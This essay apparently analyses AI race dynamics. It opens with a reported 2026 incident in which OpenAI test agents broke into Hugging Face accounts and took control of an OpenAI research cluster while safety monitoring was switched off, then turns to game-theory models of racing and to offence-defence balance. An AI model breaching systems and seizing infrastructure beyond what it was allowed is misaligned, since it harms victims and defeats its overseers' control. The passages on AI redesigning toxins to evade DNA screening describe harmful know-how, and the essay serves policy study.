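The damage was small for such a large attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents entered four accounts on four online services in all. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud provider, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

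OpenAI was harmed too. After Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, agents kept working on OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. OpenAI did not connect its tests with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, and the incident does not establish it. People could undo the harm in this incident, but they were also lucky. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest.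 The investigators think some outside process killed them, but do not know what it was.

#### What it means for the strategic objection

OpenAI had useful safety methods but left them off this test, which was meant to measure what the models were capable of. It later found that running the agents with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is evidence against an argument made by a reader of the LessWrong post on alignment, that a company that had worked to find a safety method would surely use it. It also shows that a company's product can be safe when its laboratory is not. Building safety into the model itself might have helped, because OpenAI would have had fewer separate protections to leave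 off.

Other companies' safe models did not protect the victim, Hugging Face, either. When it tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, their safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack code. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The attackers faced no such restriction. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards, and it is right, because providers could solve much of the problem by giving known defenders a less restricted version in advance.

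The incident is good evidence that danger does not require a hostile actor. It is weaker evidence of how often careful companies will make such mistakes, though Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### What changes when one developer becomes safe?

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of releasing a model that does serious harm. The chance that none of them releases one in a given year is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one such release is about 18%.

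| What changes | Chance of serious harm in one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 87% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 17% | 84% |
| All ten halve their risk | 10% | 63% |
| A defence stops four in five dangerous releases from doing harm | 4% | 33% |
| Nine developers become perfectly safe | 2% | 18% |

Making one developer perfectly safe hardly changes the total risk. A modest improvement that every developer adopts reduces it far more, and a defence that works four times out of five reduces it about as much as making eight of the ten developers perfectly safe. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever many developers carry similar risks.

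Real risks are correlated. Developers use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so the same flaw could appear in several models at once. In the extreme case, where all ten always fail in the same years, the yearly risk is only 2%, but making one developer safe doesn't reduce it. Defences can also fail together, because an attack that gets past a defence once will probably get past it again until somebody fixes the weakness.

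Developers also probably differ in how risky they are, and the first to adopt a safe design will probably be those who were already careful. If nine of ten developers become perfectly safe but the tenth has a 10% yearly chance of causing serious harm, the total yearly risk is still 10%. Open-weight models make it even harder to count the sources of risk, because the people who could misuse one far outnumber the developers.

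Builders of safe AI have two good ways to respond to the danger from other developers' models. They can use their own systems to defend everyone, or they can try to get all developers to build AI the same way.

### Can safe AI defend everyone else?

A safe model can look for security holes so people can fix them, watch a network for intruders, or help design a vaccine. How much this helps depends on the offence–defence balance, a term from the study of war for how hard it is to attack compared with defending. The balance differs between technologies and can shift as both sides spend more.

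*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more, with software as one of its cases. As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 security holes, and attackers and defenders search for them separately with equally good tools. Attackers can use only the holes they find and the defenders miss.

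- If each side finds 10% of the holes, attackers can expect to have 9 they can use.
- If each side finds 50%, they have 25.
- If each side finds 90%, they are back to 9, and at 99% they have about 1.

Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. This is encouraging for the long run, but only if defenders get through the period when attackers have the advantage and fix each vulnerability they find.

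#### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for pessimism in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good for humanity, or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons happen to need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have made them at home.

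Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually give people abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make countries cooperate. Among billions of people, a few would use a weapon that destroyed everything. If such a weapon has no affordable defence, the remaining options are to prevent its invention, keep it out of nearly everyone's hands, or watch people closely enough to stop them in time. Bostrom takes global surveillance seriously as a possible answer, but also describes how badly it could go wrong.

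He did not claim to have proved the hypothesis, which is about technology in general. AI is relevant because it could speed up invention and give more people expert help. Nobody knows whether there is a black ball within reach. Someone who thinks there is will see defence as a way to gain time, while someone who thinks there is a practical defence against every attack can reasonably make defence the whole plan.

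#### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers a more hopeful approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, usually read as defensive acceleration. People would deliberately speed up technologies that make defence easier, rather than speed up or slow down all technology. Examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air, early detection of diseases and tools for checking information. Buterin also wants the defences to be decentralised, because he thinks a single company or government strong enough to protect everybody would also be strong enough to rule them.

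The main advantage of this approach is that it works without the consent of dangerous developers. A hospital with secure computers is harder to attack whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway AI agent. Such defences would still be useful if the worst fears about AI turned out to be wrong. Their weakness is that they might not be ready in time if superintelligent AI came quickly. Buterin accepted this in a follow-up essay in January 2025, and considered a temporary worldwide cut in computing power as a last resort.

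### The evidence from cybersecurity

AI also helped the defenders in the Hugging Face attack. An AI system sorting through security alerts first raised the alarm. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, work that would normally take days. The attack also exposed previously unknown security holes in Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's software store, which the companies have since closed.

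But fixing a security flaw can show attackers where it is. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, and that each attack needed only one click from the victim. Browser makers can respond by shipping updates faster. Organisations such as hospitals and factories often can't update quickly, because a machine may have to stop working while someone updates and tests it.

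The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute on this point. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue is right that a defence is easy to copy once it exists, and his own company could not have analysed the attack so easily without an open-weight model. But Papadatos's argument is stronger for the places where a successful attack would do most harm, because they tend to change slowly.

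If open models let attackers download today's best hacking abilities in 4 to 7 months, an organisation that repairs its systems within weeks can use the best closed models to get ahead of them. One that takes a year will fall behind, even if its suppliers find every hole first. In the example of the 100 holes, AI has made both sides much better at searching, but each hole stays open until someone repairs it, so the long-run advantage of defenders depends at least as much on maintenance as on AI.

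Defence also depends on the defender's AI being roughly as good as the attacker's, which is why Karnofsky expects the cautious players in his minefield analogy to need powerful AI of their own.

### Biology is a harder case

Software companies can release a fix overnight, but protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. In early 2020 researchers designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and approval then took most of the year, and making and distributing enough doses took longer, while the virus spread around the world. AI can shorten the design stage, but that stage was already fast.

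In biology, the difficulty of laboratory work helps defenders somewhat, because an attacker needs practical skill as well as instructions. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) by giving 153 people with little experience a set of virology laboratory tasks and letting half of them use AI models as well as the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against about 7% of the others, which is not a meaningful difference. This is evidence that practical skill was still a barrier at the time. But the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and today's models are well ahead of those from mid-2025, so the study can't show that the barrier will last.

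The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards work only while the companies control access to the models. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, defenders have to rely on other barriers.

Many companies that make DNA to order provide one such barrier by checking orders for dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the checking software often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing the problem in *Science* in 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. This is a strong example of defensive acceleration, since the fix came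 before any known attack. But the software still missed some sequences, and it can't help when a supplier doesn't check orders.

A defence that stops four attacks in five would be a great success against fraud or ransomware, but with engineered pandemics, the one attack that gets through could kill millions of people. So it makes sense to support broad publication of AI that helps secure software and still oppose publishing a model that gives strong help with biological weapons. General-purpose models complicate this position because the same weights may contain both abilities.

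### Do safe methods spread?

The other reply is that safe methods spread beyond the company that invents them. Amodei's version is the "race to the top", which he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He means that a company can show that a responsible practice is workable, and competition will then push others to match it. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

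Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. Publishing safety research also lets rivals adopt it directly.

This account is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from the head of the company that benefits from it. One example that fits is training models on human preferences, which began partly as safety research, in work that Amodei co-wrote in 2017. Every major developer now uses some form of it, but it spread because it made chatbots more useful and easier to sell. That favors Bengio's design if it reasons better than its rivals, as he expects, but a safe design with drawbacks for users would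 spread less easily.

Moonshot may be a more recent case. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company reduced the hacking material in the model's data before it published the weights. If so, a Chinese developer has acted on concern about misuse although no American law obliges it to. Yet AISI found the same model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. It might have been more dangerous without the cut, but a model that is very good at programming can probably work out much of hacking for itself, so removing some of the data may achieve less than it seems to.

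Companies also copy the easier parts of a safety practice more readily than the harder ones. A developer can publish a risk report, or remove some training data, without changing how it builds models. Adopting Scientist AI would require it to give up the training method that makes its agents more capable. OpenAI began to require monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning, during all training and testing in which they use tools, only after the OpenAI incident. This suggests that alarm can sometimes change a company's practices when another developer's example does not, but an industry can learn this way only if its accidents are small enough to survive.

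Concern for reputation also won't restrain some of the people who might build a dangerous model. Criminals do not compete with Anthropic for university recruits, and a state that wants an AI weapon may welcome restrictions that its rivals put on their own AI. Such a state might still copy methods that keep AI under its control, but these methods could also make the weapon more reliable.

Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company, because others pay it the most attention, but he concedes that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record shows the strategy has been worth it, and he says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Whether Anthropic's example outweighs the pressure it puts on rivals depends on how they respond when they fall behind.

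## Does competition make developers take more risk?

In most formal models of an AI race, competition leads developers to take more risk than they would if they acted together. An important exception is that even purely selfish developers may hold back when a disaster would ruin everyone and they can see and respond to each other's moves.

The models use game theory to work out what each party would do if it pursued its own interests and expected the others to do the same. They solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party could gain by changing only its own choice. None of the models uses data about how AI companies behave, so their numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

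### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

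A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the stronger one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing a level just below 0.2. That would give it almost a 20% chance of success, which is better than the 0 it gets by losing. But if the leader chose 0.3, the runner-up could catch up only by taking no precautions, and disaster would be certain if it won. So the leader settles on 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. A leader with an advantage of 1 or more could be completely safe and still win.

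Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. Two equal teams each win half the time, but five each win a fifth of the time, so each has less reason to be careful. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows a rival is close behind can tell whether a shortcut would change the result, while a team that knows nothing can't. Lower enmity reduces the risk. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for two fully informed teams drops from 42% to 23%.

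Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. If µ is 10, so that capability matters far more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

In their model of the race, Armstrong and colleagues assume that every gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount. If Bengio is right that his design would reason better than present models, this trade-off disappears, and developers lose this reason to skimp on safety. The model also assumes that teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, and that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Both assumptions may make taking risks look better than it is.

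### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

In that race, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model has two states and a "decisiveness" parameter, m, which determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small shortcut then gives a larger advantage.

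When both states' capabilities are public, the states may learn that they are far apart, which lets both be more careful, or that they are nearly level, which leads them to cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer overall when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, public knowledge makes the race less safe once m, the measure of decisiveness, passes about 6.

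Emery-Xu and colleagues give examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. In the case of Sputnik, by contrast, public knowledge helped start a race, because it showed the Americans that they were close behind in space. These examples fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they are not much of a test.

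Anyone can compare AI models once companies release them, and the leading companies are close together, which is when public knowledge does the most harm. It is unknown whether the AI race is decisive enough for that harm to outweigh the benefit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, each state has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions reduce only part of the total risk. This version seems closer to AI development, where a company can cause an accident long before anyone wins the race.

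A state that is behind may also gamble by using a risky technology before it has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard usually waits if it is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. The danger is greater when the laggard is capable and the leader is a bitter enemy.

### When selfish firms would hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. They ask whether firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without being forced to. They published the model in September 2026, soon after the heads of several AI companies had spoken in favour of pacing.

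Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster could strike and permanently end both firms' profits. After a pause begins, the danger remains until the threshold catches up with the existing models.

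A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's advances. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

The simplest case is a constant hazard, λ, whenever either firm is above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but the risk of disaster works like an extra discount of λ. Measured in years of current profit, the two outcomes are worth:

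both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing pays at least as well when the bottom of its fraction is no larger than the bottom of the other:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. The discount rate cancels out, but patience favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold.

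If r is 15%, α − β is 10% and g is 0.5, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit. Racing is worth 20 years with no hazard, 14.3 at a hazard of 2% a year, 10 at 5% and 8.3 at 7%. Racing is therefore worth more than pacing only if the hazard is below 5% a year.

Both firms may prefer pacing and still end up racing, so the hazard level at which racing stops being an equilibrium needs a separate calculation. Suppose α is 20%, β is 10%, and a leading firm at the threshold faces a rival that always races. If the leader paces for two years, it gives up one unit of capability, which reduces its later profits by about 20%. Pacing is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids over those two years totals more than 20%, or 10% a year. In general, this second cutoff is (1 − g)α.

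| Hazard | With the numbers above | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% | Only pacing |

Below 5%, either firm would gain by racing even if its rival kept to the safe speed. Between 5% and 10%, each firm does best by matching what it expects the other to do, and both would be better off if both kept to the safe speed. Above 10%, a leader would sometimes slow down even if its rival never did, so it is no longer stable for both firms to always race.

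Under the pacing plan, firms still race from some starting points. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader also keeps racing if safety has fallen too far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting. Someone who thinks frontier AI has already left safety research far behind should therefore expect less restraint than the table suggests.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 4%, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the safe speed. Work on safe designs can help in this way, provided the results raise the safe speed for every leading developer and not just for the researchers' own company.

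Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster. Firms that also cared about everyone else would pace at a lower hazard. But 5% a year is a high hazard, and a firm acts on the hazard it believes in, so a firm that thinks the danger is small will race whatever the true hazard is.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

AI companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag before a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the lag. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but by then it is too late to catch up.

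The stronger the case for pacing, the more secrecy is possible before pacing stops being an equilibrium. With the numbers above and a hazard of 7% a year, pacing remains an equilibrium for any lag up to about 4.7 years. That limit falls to about one year at a hazard of 5.5% and to less than three months at 5.1%. Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal progress.

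In their model, a hidden system endangers nobody until its release. That is too optimistic, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased AI model.

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when developers know about each other's progress, while here secrecy makes it more dangerous. The results differ because developers who choose only once can't respond to what a rival does next, so learning that the rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Developers who keep choosing can respond when they see a rival speed up, and the expected response can deter the rival from doing so.

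### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would cost them their profits. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared disaster makes no difference once a race is under way.

Tan's model has two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. Its AI is safe with probability π and is then worth V. Otherwise both states suffer a ruin that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

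leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I. The ruin appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out.

For example, suppose the prize is 50, the cost of deploying is 10, the chance of safety is 80% and the cost of ruin is 200. The leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 40, so each state would rather lead. If the cost of ruin doubles to 400, the leader expects to lose 50 and the follower 80, so leading is still better by 30. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 62.5, and doubling the cost of ruin raises the upper end to 112.5.

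The algebra is right, but it compares only deploying first with letting a rival deploy. If neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is better than losing 10. Tan justifies omitting this case by assuming that the rival's acceleration is already the default. This in effect assumes the third premise of the strategic objection, that someone will build a dangerous system. A state that is certain of this has little reason to hold back, but the model can't be used to determine whether that certainty is justified.

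The effect is stronger if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If the loss from ruin is 200, leading is worth an extra 20. That bonus grows with the size of the loss, so the people most worried about catastrophe may have the most reason to race.

Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make developers put up collateral that they lose if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice the cost of ruin to each state. He admits nobody could pay that if the ruin were global, though a smaller amount would still discourage some unsafe deployments. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to be guaranteed 44% of it before states would wait as long as their joint interest requires.

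*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the option of holding back together. Two states can either race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races gains speed but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The harm from a catastrophe is a multiple of the value of winning safely.

If the states are tied and the winner takes everything, a joint pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, each state does best by pausing even if the other races. These figures assume that luck plays a small part in the race. A government that took extinction seriously could easily judge a catastrophe to be worse than either threshold.

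Unequal states may behave differently. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses whether or not the laggard does, but the laggard races. The laggard would pause too only if it considered a catastrophe at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

The model's version of a "pause" is optimistic, because a paused state can still reach superintelligence and is certain to be safe if it does. No existing method offers that certainty. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, but their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but gives little indication of how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. Two of the paper's writers have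 ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### How much faster is a race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and a common limit. Its model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three.

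Racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A single rule that set the same share for all of them, chosen only to maximise their combined payoff, would cut that share drastically, to 0.06%. The period would then last 69 months and the risk would be 6%. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%.

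The companies race because each needs a much larger reduction in hazard to justify another month of delay than a common rule would require. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting the payoff a month later. A racing company counts only a third of the hazard it creates, since the other two companies bear the rest, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. Its desire to arrive first and win the market adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. Arriving first has no value for the industry as a whole, because some company will win the market at any speed.

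Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are inputs rather than findings. Gan also set the strength of commercial competition so that companies would choose to race at that speed. The comparison between racing and restraint is more useful, but it too depends on the risk assumed for racing. If that risk is 25%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 when the risk is 75%.

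It is also uncertain how much of the danger comes from the contest. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if companies already counted all the hazard they create, removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. With the 25% starting risk, these figures fall to 69% and 20%.

If one company alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The voluntary safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

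Better safety research reduces the risk, but competition cancels part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the companies respond by racing faster, it would fall only to 66%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also warn that states may respond to a safer technology by taking more risk with it. A safe design would still be worth having, but anyone who assumed that rivals would not change their behaviour would overestimate its effect.

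Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries about AI capabilities immediately, because nobody could get ahead. His model leaves out criminals and foreign rivals, so it can't be used to weigh this benefit against the dangers of open-weight models.

Gan's companies race at a 75% risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pace at a hazard of 7% a year. The results differ mainly because each of Gan's companies chooses one research share for the whole period. They can't watch their rivals and respond, so they can't reward restraint or punish a company that speeds up. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the result.

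### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Bengio and many others describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In her 2023 Time article *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, the researcher Katja Grace objected that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win this one, so rushing can be the losing move. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one of them considers sprinting because he thinks he would do it more carefully than someone else in the crowd.

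In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. An agreement to hold back then needs penalties, because each side gains by breaking it. In a coordination game, each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. An agreement then depends mainly on each side believing that the other will keep it.

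The same race can be either game. In this example, Fudenberg and Koh's two firms face a hazard of 7% a year, with the numbers used earlier, and each firm has to choose one speed and keep it forever. The first number in each pair is firm A's payoff.

| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A paces | 10, 10 | 4.5, 14.3 |
| Firm A races | 14.3, 4.5 | 8.3, 8.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B paces, A gets 14.3 by racing instead of 10, and if B races, A gets 8.3 instead of 4.5.

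Now suppose that a firm can pace for as long as its rival does, and starts racing one year after the rival speeds up.

| | Firm B paces but responds | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A paces but responds | 10, 10 | 7.6, 8.7 |
| Firm A races | 8.7, 7.6 | 8.3, 8.3 |

A developer that speeds up alone now gets 8.7, less than the 10 it would get from pacing together. The race is now a coordination game, although the hazard and the profits have not changed.

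The cost of a catastrophe can change the game too. These are one state's payoffs in Roussel and colleagues' model when the two states are level:

| Cost of catastrophe, in safe wins | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Coordination game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Neither: pausing is always better |

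Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, working for the research organisation RAND, also found that the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the harm from misalignment is large enough compared with the advantage of moving first.

The test is simpler if holding back means that nobody builds the system. If that outcome has a value of 0, a state gains from building alone only if the chance of success times the value of winning is greater than the chance of catastrophe times the harm it would do. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%. The harm of losing to a rival is not part of this calculation, but it does affect whether a state dares to trust the other.

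Even in a coordination game, states may find it hard to trust each other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the loss from a catastrophe equals the value of five safe wins, a state should pause if it sees at least a 20% chance that the other will. If the loss equals the value of two safe wins, it needs to be about 79% sure that the other will pause.

Neither label fits Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is 2% a year. The firms then get 14.3 each from racing together and 10 each from pacing together, so they don't want to escape the race. This resembles Karnofsky's later view of the real competition, in which some of those involved do not want to slow down at all.

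Two developers can also disagree about which game they are in. If one believes the hazard is 7% a year and its rival believes it is 2%, the first would hold back if it were assured that the other would too, while the second would race even with that assurance.

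## Would it be enough for the careful side to win the race?

Winning would be enough only if the winner's AI were safe and the winner used it to protect everyone from other people's dangerous AI. A careful developer that merely finishes first gains some time, but others will probably reach the same abilities within months, and some of them will be less careful.

Most people who argue for winning the race see the United States and its democratic allies as the careful side and China as the rival. This blurs the question a little, because the American side includes careless companies as well as careful ones.

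### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in June 2024 in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to do the work of billions of scientists and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had weapons 20–30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000–50,000 Iraqis. He thought superintelligence could even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding every submarine.

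If that is right, much depends on who gets there first. A dictator with robot police and soldiers would not have to worry about a coup or an uprising, so his rule might never end. Aschenbrenner also treats winning as a safety plan. A country with a two-year lead can stop for six months to make its systems safer and still be ahead, while a country with a two-month lead can't. The leader can then make the rest of the world accept safety rules. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between equals would fail, because each side would be too tempted to break it and too afraid that the other would.

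The main strength of this plan is that it deals with developers who do not want to be safe, which a safe design cannot do if they are free to ignore it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes the system at stake as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10–100 times human speed. He thinks it could be as little as one or two years away, though it might take much longer. Anyone who expects such a system has good reason to care which government controls it.

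Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more moderate case. In one of its two scenarios, American models are 12–24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies have time to set the rules. In the other, the two countries are about even. Companies on both sides then feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic does not expect either side to win the race permanently, and it argues that a large lead would make talks with China about safety more productive. The argument could be right even though Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it recommends.

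The American government also wants to lead. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title, and in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They object that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned, although that month's White House accord suggests some interest in safety.

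### What would the winner do next?

Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A winner with such an advantage would still have to use it to make anyone else's AI less dangerous.

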